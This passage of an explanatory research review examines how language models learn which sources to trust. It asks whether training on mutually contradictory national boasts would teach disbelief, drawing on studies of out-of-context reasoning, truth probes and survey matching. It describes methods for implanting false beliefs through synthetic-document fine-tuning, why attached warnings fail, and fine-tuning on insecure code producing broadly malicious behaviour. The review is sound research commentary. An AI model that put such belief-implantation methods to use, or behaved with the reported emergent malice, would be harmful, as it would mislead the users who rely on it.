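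Other studies describe the source in the prompt, so they test how a finished model uses information about reliability, not whether training can teach a model to do so. The results differ widely by model. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma's rate of following a wrong hint rose from 1.3% when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable to 58.6% at 90%, while GPT-5.4's rate changed comparatively little. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen moved towards a predictor's answer even when told that the predictor was right 0% of the time, which made its prediction evidence against that answer.

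*The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no tested model could fully keep an unreliable source from influencing its summaries, even when told to ignore that source. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that models prefer some types of source to others, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse the preference. A group with a very large body of writing could exploit this weakness by repeating its claims.

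### Right about everything except themselves

In most of the training experiments, some sources are generally right and others generally wrong. Claims of superiority are different, because writers who describe floods reliably can still be unreliable about their own rank.

Suppose each of the ten libraries contains 980 ordinary statements, 95% of them true, and 20 boasts. If 10% of the boasts across all the libraries are true, the average reliability of a statement is (0.95 × 980 + 0.10 × 20) / 1,000, or 93.3%. A model that kept a single reliability figure for each source would give every people's boast a probability of about 93%. More accurate flood records would raise that probability further. The two-tag experiment suggests that this risk is real, because its model came to rely on false definitions from a source that was usually right.

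Of these training experiments, the arithmetic world without a truthful group comes closest to testing topic-specific reliability. But each agent got an arbitrary set of operators wrong, so the model had no sound way to work out an unseen case. Boasts follow a simple pattern in which each source is unreliable about itself. Researchers could reproduce this pattern by assigning each agent its own operator and making the agent wrong about it. They would have to test the model in its default voice, with no agent named.

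*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tested whether six finished models treat a source's reliability as specific to a topic. The prompt gave the records of two inhabitants of an invented village who forecast the level of a river. One was right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Each then endorsed natural or spiritual explanations of events in the village. For example, a fever might be explained by conditions in the goat pens or by spirits of the burial ground. Five models gave a natural explanation 18 to 30 points more credence, on a 100-point scale, when the better forecaster endorsed it. For spiritual explanations, the difference was less than 6 points.

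The models had initially given the spiritual explanations almost no credence, so there was little room for a difference. Guan therefore also had them answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist. The gap persisted in four of the five models and closed in the fifth, Qwen. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the better record made a difference of 26 points for natural explanations and 6 for spiritual ones, although both had started at around 50. The sixth model, Llama 3.3, applied the record almost only to further river forecasts.

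Some models can thus apply a good record only to the subjects it seems relevant to. This does not show that they discount boasts, because neither forecaster had a record of being wrong about spirits. Guan also points out that models may have learned from their training text which speakers are associated with which subjects, without judging any evidence. Guan proposes a follow-up, again in an invented world, that would give one informant a record on natural causes and another a record on spiritual ones.

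An experiment on boasts would have to include evidence in the training text of how often boasts are true. Implicit meta-learning might work for this, because the tags that marked the two sources were only strings at the start of a sentence. A speaker's praise of his own people could also serve as a tag, if other text showed how often such praise is accurate. A corpus might contain ten peoples' claims to have the largest harvest and the biggest fleet, along with harvest tables and ship registers that refute most of them. The researchers would then add claims to be the bravest people, which no table records, and leave out every passage that warns against boasting. To succeed, the model would have to discount the claims about bravery, even though no document in the corpus says they are unreliable, and still accept the dates the same writers give for floods.

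## Experiments on conclusions that no training document states

If every book in the ten libraries says that its own people are the best, and no book points out that these claims can't all be true, a model has to combine the books to learn this. Drawing a conclusion from many training documents, none of which states it, is called out-of-context reasoning because the documents are not in the prompt, or context, when the model answers.

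### The unknown city

Treutlein and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each. Every statement gave the distance or compass direction between one of these cities and a known one, for example 16,900 km between City 50337 and Sydney. One distance puts the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance from another known city gives a second circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance determines which point is correct. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so no single statement revealed the city's location. The researchers also added random errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

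When asked which city a name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. They also assigned 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The training data contained no questions like these, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. A model that had not been fine-tuned essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the city during training and were not recalling the distances when asked.

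The statements about City 50337 all agree, apart from the added errors. Two of the other tasks are closer to the ten libraries because their documents conflict. In one, each training example recorded a single toss of a virtual coin, and the model had to learn how often the coin landed heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models were not very accurate, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin. From these answers alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 runs with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4. The share of boasts that are true is also a rate that no document states, but a boast doesn't reveal whether it is true, while the record of a toss does give the outcome.

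In the other task, each document applied one of two arithmetic rules to three numbers without naming the rule. For example, if the rules were "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", the number 10 became 9 in some documents and 30 in others. The models learned to reproduce the frequencies of these conflicting answers almost perfectly. They did poorly when they had to pick the two rules from a list of five, but still beat the researchers' baseline.

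The results also varied between runs and with the wording of the questions. Given inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could often write a simple rule such as x + 14, but it struggled with some rules that both multiply and add. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that both models attempted. Current models are much more capable than either, so these success rates may well underestimate what models can infer today.

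### Broad lessons from narrow training

Later experiments found that models can draw much broader conclusions from narrow training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) summarises several 2025 experiments by Betley and colleagues. Models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could describe the code they wrote as insecure. They also behaved badly in areas unrelated to programming, perhaps because they had picked up the malicious intent behind the code. Another model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds acted as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

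In these cases the model seems to infer what kind of author would write the training text, and then to write like that author. If boasts work the same way, a model fine-tuned on A's boasts would become more patriotic about A rather than more sceptical of patriots.

Terry's own experiment is about loyalty to groups. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 99 examples in which the assistant named a team from the American South as its favourite, and another copy on 98 examples naming teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies changed their answers to nine political questions, but in much the same way. They became more supportive of gun rights, supported abortion, and occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1 on a scale from 0 to 9, whereas the original model almost always answered 9. When Terry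 asked for reasons, the copies sometimes defended these ratings and sometimes contradicted them or produced nonsense.

Terry suggests that the copies may have just learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declines to do, or that fine-tuning made them less coherent. If he had trained only the Southern copy, he could easily have mistaken the shift for a conclusion about the South. An experiment on boasts would need a similar comparison, such as a model trained on equally opinionated text in which the opinions don't conflict.

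### Warnings that have little effect

In 2026, researchers reported that models often fail to learn a correction that every document states, which is surprising if models can infer facts that nobody told them. They named this effect negation neglect. They made up six false claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim they used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes many varied documents that treat the claim as true, and researchers train another model on them. For this experiment, they also added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the story was false and that nobody should believe it.

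The main experiments used a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, for each claim. The researchers asked 50 questions per claim and counted how often the model answered as if the claim were true.

| What the model had read | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
| Training documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
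| The same warned documents, but in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Training documents that also gave the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Training documents that denied the claim within the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims) |

The warnings therefore lowered belief by only about four percentage points in training, although the model mostly understood them in a prompt. Repeating a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model. In the smaller model, belief rose from 12% to above 97% with each of four other kinds of label, including notes that the claim was fictional or had a 3% chance of being true.

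Hints about the source have also had little effect. *Believe It or Not* rewrote its synthetic documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model adopted the false claim about equally often in all three cases. Agreement among the documents had a much larger effect. In the experiment with two meaningless tags, by contrast, the model could learn each source's track record from other documents.

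The denial worked when it was in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The 7% in the table came from a similar denial that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied that he was one when asked openly, but sometimes wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words connected with dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

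To find out why the warnings fail, the researchers trained a model on documents that described an invented 2015 eruption of Vesuvius and carried these warnings, together with 150 questions whose answers did not endorse the claim. The model learned to deny the eruption, and it predicted new documents of the same kind as well as a model trained without the questions, with loss falling from 2.00 to 1.12 for both. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents, belief in the eruption quickly returned. They conclude that models have an inductive bias, meaning a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, towards treating the claim as true. They don't know where this bias comes from.

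It is also unclear how far the effect extends to pretraining. Models are pretrained on many documents about Hogwarts and do not come to treat it as real, but many of those documents describe it as fiction. Fine-tuning on one topic also leaves unusual traces in a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing in unrelated text weakens these traces but also affects how far the model adopts the false fact.

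### What false documents do to other beliefs

A model might repeat a false claim without connecting it to anything else it has learned. *Believe It or Not* tested this by training Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F. The study then looked for the false temperature in the model's code for a smart oven and its estimates of bakery running costs. Most of the beliefs spread to such tasks, although the most implausible ones spread less. Making the training documents more varied, without changing their number, hardly affected the answers to direct questions but made the beliefs spread further. A people's boasts also appear in varied documents, including histories, songs and schoolbooks.

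More reasoning didn't remove the false beliefs. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-32B, to think longer and look for contradictions with what it knew, its answers barely changed. The most implausible facts could still make a model behave inconsistently. A model trained to believe gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but rejected it when asked to find the errors in a text.

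*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests whether learning one falsehood makes two small Llama models worse at telling true from false in general, using probes that give each statement a probability of being true. In the 8-billion-parameter model, true statements originally scored 0.88 higher than false ones on average. After training on one of three false facts, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel-booking dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on correct mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content can't be the only cause. The test set had only 40 statements.

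The effects on related beliefs were mixed too. After training on bad baking instructions, the larger model's probability for the target claim rose by 0.38, but its probability for related claims fell by 0.02. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probability for related claims rose by 0.27. Training on a third false fact, that the results of mathematical expressions depend on a person's location, raised the probability for related claims in both models.

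Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured something similar by asking models whether people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real examples from invented ones, although their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The training did not make them believe everything, since words such as "false" and "wrong" still showed up in their internal activity when they processed other false facts.

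### Which result applies to boasts?

A model that infers where City 50337 is can more easily predict every distance in the documents about that city, so training favors the inference. Treating boasts as false doesn't make them easier to predict, just as a model could predict the documents about Vesuvius equally well whether or not it treated them as true.

However, the documents about Vesuvius all described the same eruption, whereas each boast has nine rivals. If B is the best people, A is not, and explicit denials did work in the experiments on negation neglect. One of the researchers has described from memory an unpublished trial in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the more implausible claims, belief ended up near zero. But the models already had good reason to doubt those claims, and they may have no such knowledge about which people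 is best. B's boast also denies A's only by implication, so a model would have to make the inference being tested before it could treat the boast as a denial.

The same experiments suggest that a stated correction could fail too. A warning in a preface that a national history exaggerates resembles the warnings that had little effect. "A is not the best people" resembles the wording that worked, but a remark about every modern state, like Sumner's, doesn't specifically deny any one people's boast. A model could learn to repeat such remarks when asked about boasting in general and still favour A when asked about A.

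Sutradhar and Roger showed that a model can learn how to treat a whole class of statements. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents that each followed a tag containing a false fact and treated that fact as true. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The original model treated these facts as its own knowledge in 9% of its answers, compared with 65% after training on 100 different facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned to treat whatever was in the tag as true because the text that followed always agreed with it. A model might similarly learn to treat boasts as unreliable if later text regularly contradicted them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) likewise interprets the preference for reliable sources as something the model infers from how well each source matches other training data.

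Superiority claims are therefore closer to the cases in which models fail to learn disbelief than to the unknown city, at least where the text contains no check on the claims. This is an inference from related experiments, since no published study appears to have tested whether models infer the contradiction among their training documents. *Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closest. It continues a model's pretraining on true and false versions of the same statements, with false shares such as 10%, 50% or 90%. It measures which version the model comes to prefer, but doesn't test whether the model becomes more doubtful of other statements of the same kind.

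Researchers could test this directly by training one model on A's library alone and another on all ten libraries, with the same number of boasts by A in each corpus and no comments on boasting. They would then ask both models about an eleventh people that appears in neither corpus. If the model trained on ten libraries assigned a lower probability than the other model to that people's boast, but the same probability to its flood dates, the contradiction between the boasts would be the likely cause. Asking how many of the ten peoples can be the best would show little, because a model can infer the answer from the meaning of "best" when it processes the question.

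## Truth and consistency inside models

A model might internally treat boasts as less credible and still repeat them, or it might say that boasts are less credible without relying on that judgment. To look for such mismatches, researchers train small classifiers called probes on the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces when the model processes a statement.

The simplest probes multiply each of a layer's activations by a fixed weight and add up the results. The weights can be found by averaging the activations for true statements and subtracting the average for false ones. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The difference, (2, −1), is a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate. A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. The average for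 true statements scores 5 and the average for false ones scores 0, so the probe classifies the new statement as true because its score is closer to 5.

Such directions can work across different subjects. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a single boundary that separates "2 + 2 = 4" from "The capital city of France is Rome". But the paper defines the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of the training examples. This definition is a problem for boasts, though not for facts that most writers get right, such as the capital of France.

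### How a truth direction can form

Language models are trained only to predict text, so it isn't obvious why they would develop a truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues propose an explanation based on the assumption that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false statements alongside other false ones. If a page calls the moon landing a hoax, a model that represents this claim as false can assign a higher probability to the page also calling the Earth flat.

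The assumption that false claims tend to appear together was checked on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "false". Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often as chance would predict. This is fairly weak support because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that talks never took place would contain a "false" event.

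The main experiment used an artificial world. Each document named a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, for example "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the documents both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that has memorised the correct answers can predict the second attribute better if it notices whether the first one was correct. With a very large number of possible attributes, noticing this saves

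H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per document. The saving is a full bit if half the documents are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The model had one attention layer, which mixes information from earlier words into the current position. After training, the subject "capital of France" added its expected attribute, "Paris", and subtracted itself. The attribute "Paris" added "capital of France" and subtracted itself. These terms cancel for a correct pair, but four remain if the attribute is "Rome". If all the weights are 1, the squared length of the sum is 0 for the correct pair and 4 for the incorrect one.

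The next step, normalisation, rescales the activations to a standard length. After a correct pair, the list contains little besides the memorised answer for the second subject, so the model predicts that answer confidently. After an incorrect pair, leftover values make the answer stand out less, and the model is less confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model, a linear boundary can separate true from false only after normalisation.

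In a version with 512 subjects and 99% true documents, the model memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches, but still predicted them with near certainty after a false pair. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, and the model became less confident after false pairs around the same time. The direction appeared later when 99.9% of the documents were true, and never appeared when all of them were. Small standard models trained on simple English statements went through the same two phases, though each learned only one kind of fact.

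Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, on statements about which language a person speaks. A linear probe separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and final layers. The correct answer to the next sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the activations in one layer towards the "true" side tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. The researchers call their one-layer model a proof of concept and think Llama is unlikely to work in exactly the same way.

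### Accurate about floods, boastful about rank

In the artificial world, the two statements in a document were always either both correct or both random. A patriotic library, by contrast, can mix correct flood dates with false boasts. Ravfogel and colleagues did not train a model on such a mix, but their formula allows a prediction.

Suppose that 95% of the ordinary statements in each of the ten libraries are true, but only one people's boasts are true. A correct flood date then gives no information about whether the next boast is true, because all ten libraries are equally accurate about floods. Carrying a truth signal over from the flood date to the boast would not lower the loss, so training would not favor it. The boasts within a library are either all true or all false, but a signal that tracked this would only record whose library it was.

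The prediction changes if boastful libraries are less accurate in general. Boasts would then occur beside wrong dates and invented casualty figures, and a model would learn to be less confident about dates near a boast, because linking the two could lower its loss. It is harder to predict whether the boasts themselves would end up on the false side of the boundary, since the false attributes in the experiment were random and boasts follow a rule.

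A bigger problem is that the artificial world defines the true attribute as the one that occurs most often with a subject. If people A wrote 55% of the boasts, "the best people is A" would count as true and the other nine peoples' boasts as errors. A probe could then find a clear truth direction in a model that had only learned which claim was most common.

### A rule of logic in place of labels

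An ordinary probe is trained on statements labeled true or false, but nobody can reliably label a claim like "A is the best people". *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which replaces the labels with the rule that a claim and its negation cannot both be true.

Researchers give the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" example, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect which word came last. They then train a linear probe that turns the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that "Yes" is true and p⁻ that "No" is true, and minimise the average of

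[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because without this term a probe could satisfy the rule by always outputting 0.5. A probe that gave 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.6 to "No" would have a loss of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt for the model UnifiedQA opened with wrongly answered questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The datasets covered topics where people largely agree on the answers, such as film reviews, news topics and common sense, and the models are now several generations old.

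The rule misses contradictions between boasts because it compares each claim only with its own negation. A probe that gives every "Yes" a probability of 1 and every "No" a probability of 0 has a loss of zero, even though the ten boasts cannot all be true. A probe that gives each boast the correct probability, the ideal reader's 10%, has a slightly higher loss of 0.1² = 0.01 per question.

### Banana, shed and Alice

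Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved more generally that both terms of the loss are zero when p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, for any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. For example, h could mark the questions whose answer is yes, or the questions with an even number of letters.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers tested whether CCS finds them in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted with 100% accuracy which word the prompt contained. Similarly, when the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted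 her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic. She classified them correctly except when they were about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. A researcher who ran CCS once could therefore have mistaken Alice's view for the model's. Farquhar and colleagues also say they can't be sure what their probes track. In the film experiment, a probe might only detect whether Alice's word and the final word match.

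They also expect models to represent superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups and cultures, because this helps to predict text from the internet. Such beliefs can be consistent. A patriot of people A believes that A is the best and that the other nine peoples are not, which satisfies both the negation rule and the rule that at most one people can be the best. Adding the second rule to the loss would exclude a probe that accepts all ten boasts, but not a probe that matches the beliefs of any one people's patriots or one that rejects every boast.

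Later work has addressed parts of the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. It proposes grouping similar examples and normalising each group separately. This may help with added words like "Banana", but it doesn't identify which of several consistent viewpoints belongs to the model's default voice.

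Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested several kinds of probe on Llama 2 and OLMo and found that preceding sentences often changed the results, even when they were irrelevant. They acknowledge that a probe may measure how commonly people hold a belief, so its result for a boast could mostly reflect how many people support it. They also moved a premise's activations along the truth direction and observed whether a related statement moved too. The results suggest that the direction causally affects the model's inferences. With boasts, researchers could move "B is the best people" towards true and see whether "A is the best people" moves towards false. That would test whether the model connects the two claims, but not whether it learned the connection from conflicting texts.

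### Neither true nor false

CCS also penalises a probe for being unsure, although a model may have no basis for judging many claims. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore uses three categories. A statement counts as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it above some threshold, as false if that knowledge supports its negation above a threshold, and as neither otherwise.

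In tests of 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, common two-way probes often confidently classified statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", as true or false. A three-way probe, which can also classify a statement as neither, did considerably better. The directions it found for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth doesn't necessarily mean that a model represents a statement as false.

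Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention contested claims as another case in which a model may lack sufficient support, but they tested only invented names. "Neither true nor false" may not be the right category for a boast. If ten rival peoples make boasts and exactly one is true, an ideal reader gives each boast a probability of 10% and its negation 90%. With a threshold of 80%, all ten boasts count as false, including the true one. With two rivals, each boast has a probability of 50% and counts as neither. A model trained on no text about a people would also put that people's boast in the "neither" category, so a "neither" result alone would not indicate a meta-level correction.

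### Training a model on its own conclusions

Other researchers have tried to remove contradictions by training a model further. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* uses small models that had learned contradictions from simulated authors with conflicting rankings, which the paper illustrates as tennis players ordered by height. Some models violated the rule "if 1 is taller than 2 and 2 is taller than 3, then 1 is taller than 3" in one in five of the tested combinations.

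The remedy had 600 rounds. In each, a program picked 200 sentences that the model rated very likely and had the model continue each of them five times. The program kept well-formed sentences from the highest-scoring continuations, blanked out the word for "taller" or "shorter" and trained the model to fill it in. Since the original texts contained short arguments, the continuations tended to state what the chosen sentences implied.

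In one group of models, violations fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement, so the gain came from training on the models' own continuations. With 25 authors, models trained on authors who disagreed more sharply finished with fewer violations than models trained on authors who agreed more. The authors' rankings were random apart from some shared background beliefs, so there was no true order of heights to recover. The experiment therefore shows that contradictory text can lead to a consistent view, but not that the view will be accurate.

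Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, extended the procedure to new evidence. They trained models on 60 such collections of text, then on the models' own continuations, and then introduced a statement that contradicted something all the texts' authors had assumed. Models that kept training on their own text adjusted related beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Without this self-training, the models had trouble keeping their beliefs coherent. Given a newly found harvest record, a model of the ten peoples might likewise revise several rankings at once.

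If there is no such record, the procedure can use only the boasts. Suppose that each writer ranks their own people first and the others at random, and that A's writers produce 55% of the text while writers from each of the other nine peoples produce 5%. A model that matches these shares gives "A ranks above B" a probability of 75%, which is the 55 points from A's writers plus half of the 40 points from the writers of C to J. It gives "B ranks above C" 50%. These probabilities don't violate the rule about chains of comparisons, so they need no repair. But the self-training starts from the model's strongest beliefs, and here those beliefs put A above each of the others, so it would probably strengthen A's lead.

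### Three claims, at most one of them true

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the claims that A, B and C, respectively, are the best people. We can make these consistent by treating the claims as independent, discarding every combination in which more than one is true, and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

| Remaining possibility | Calculation | Product | Share of the total |
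|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's claim is true | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.054 | 55% |
| Only B's claim is true | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.024 | 24% |
| Only C's claim is true | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.014 | 14% |
| None is true | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.006 | 6% |

A is now more than twice as probable as B, although the two started almost level, because the calculation compares the claims by their odds, p / (1 − p), which are 9 for A, 4 for B and about 2.3 for C. All three claims lose probability, which may make the result look like a meta-level correction even though it widens A's lead. A gentler method would divide each probability by their sum, 2.4, giving 37.5%, 33.3% and 29.2%, with A still first and no probability left for "none".

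On the same scale, "none" has odds of 1, so it is the most probable answer only if every claim starts below one half. With starting probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, "none" gets 43% and A gets 28%. If a model starts by giving each boast a probability above one half, consistency alone will not make "none" the most probable answer, however many rivals there are.

If all three claims start at 90%, each ends up at 32%, close to the one third that an ideal reader would give each claim, knowing that one of the three peoples is the best. The split is even only because the starting probabilities were equal. If they depend on how much each people has written, requiring consistency increases the advantage of the people that has written the most.

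## Comparing models' opinions with opinion surveys

If a model only repeats its training text, it should answer a question about taxes or immigration roughly as the writers of that text would. Nobody can poll those writers, so researchers use public opinion surveys instead. They give the model a multiple-choice question from a survey, record the probability it assigns to each answer, and measure how far these probabilities are from the shares of respondents who chose each answer.

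A common measure is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum of |P(answer) − Q(answer)| over all answers

P(answer) is the share of people who chose an answer, and Q(answer) is the model's probability for it. The distance is 0 if the two match exactly and 1 if they have no answer in common. Suppose a survey asks how much people trust their government, and 40% answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model that always answers "a great deal" is at a distance of ½ × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6. A model that gives each answer 25% is at a distance of only 0.2, although equal probabilities contain no information about public opinion.

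### The first studies

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers with Americans' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. It accounts for the order of the answer options, so if everyone says "a great deal", "a fair amount" is a smaller error than "not at all". In the example above, the model that always gives one answer would score 0.67 and the one that guesses evenly would score 0.83, so scores near 0.8 are less impressive than they look.

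| Survey respondents | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

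The table compares two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the post-trained text-davinci-003. Santurkar and colleagues describe the difference between the company's base and post-trained models as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. But text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group in the table, probably because it usually gave more than 99% probability to a single answer, and large groups of people are rarely that unanimous. The distance grew less for liberals than for the other groups. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers resembled the most common ones among liberals and moderates.

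The base models didn't match the public's opinions either. Each of 60 demographic groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. A model could match its training text perfectly and still differ from the public, because the people who write most of the internet are not a random sample of Americans.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a post-trained Anthropic model 2,556 questions from international surveys. On average, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. This is roughly what one would expect from a model trained mostly on English text.

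On single questions, however, the model's answers could be far from those of all these people. It gave a probability of only 1.35% to the answer that a strong economy matters more than a good democracy, which 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians had chosen. When the researchers asked how a Russian would answer, the model sometimes overestimated how common a view was. It gave 73.9% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians hold. Durmus and colleagues were surprised that the amount of training on human feedback did not strongly affect whose opinions the model's answers resembled.

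### Post-training narrows the answers

Because the pretraining loss rewards matching frequencies, a base model's answers should vary about as much as the text does. Post-training usually doesn't aim for this match. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested the difference by telling models how often to give each answer, for example A 70% of the time and B 30%, and then asking 200 times. Over five such tasks, the average distance between the requested split and the models' answers was 0.19 to 0.20 for three base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for their post-trained versions.

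The developers of OLMo 2 released the model at every stage of its training, so the researchers could measure the distance at each one. It was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after training on sample replies, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining of another model, Qwen2.5, did not increase its distance, so the increase in OLMo 2 probably came from the kind of training rather than the amount.

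Yet a model can estimate a distribution of opinions more accurately than its simulated answers reproduce it. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew questions as 100 imaginary respondents, and the distance between the pooled answers and the real ones was 0.46. When they prompted the model to estimate the public's answers directly, the distance fell to 0.22. Raising the temperature helps little. On some of the artificial tasks, GPT-4o gave one answer such a high probability that restoring a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting is 2.

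This narrowing also happens when there are no opinions to weigh. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of attempts. Narrowing therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has weighed the opinions and sided with the majority.

A narrow range of answers can also look like caution. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) describes a six-item questionnaire with five options per item. When the prompt described no respondent, 60% of the answers were the middle option and none were the second or fourth. The entropy, a measure of spread, was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 among real people. It rose to 2.01 bits when the prompt included information from one other questionnaire. A preference for the middle option is therefore weak evidence that a model has considered both sides.

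### How well models predict a population

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. They compare a model's distance from the human answers with that of an even split:

score = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even split))

A perfect match scores 100 and an even split scores 0. In the example about trust in government, the model that always answers "a great deal" would score 100 × (1 − 0.6/0.2) = −200, though the benchmark actually averages the denominator over each dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, the best base model scored 15.9, and ten models scored below zero. The leading models date from early 2025 and scores rose with model size, so current models may do better.

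Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank as people disagreed more (correlation −0.94) and disappeared when the entropy of their answers reached about 80% of its maximum. Above that level, post-training made the predictions worse.

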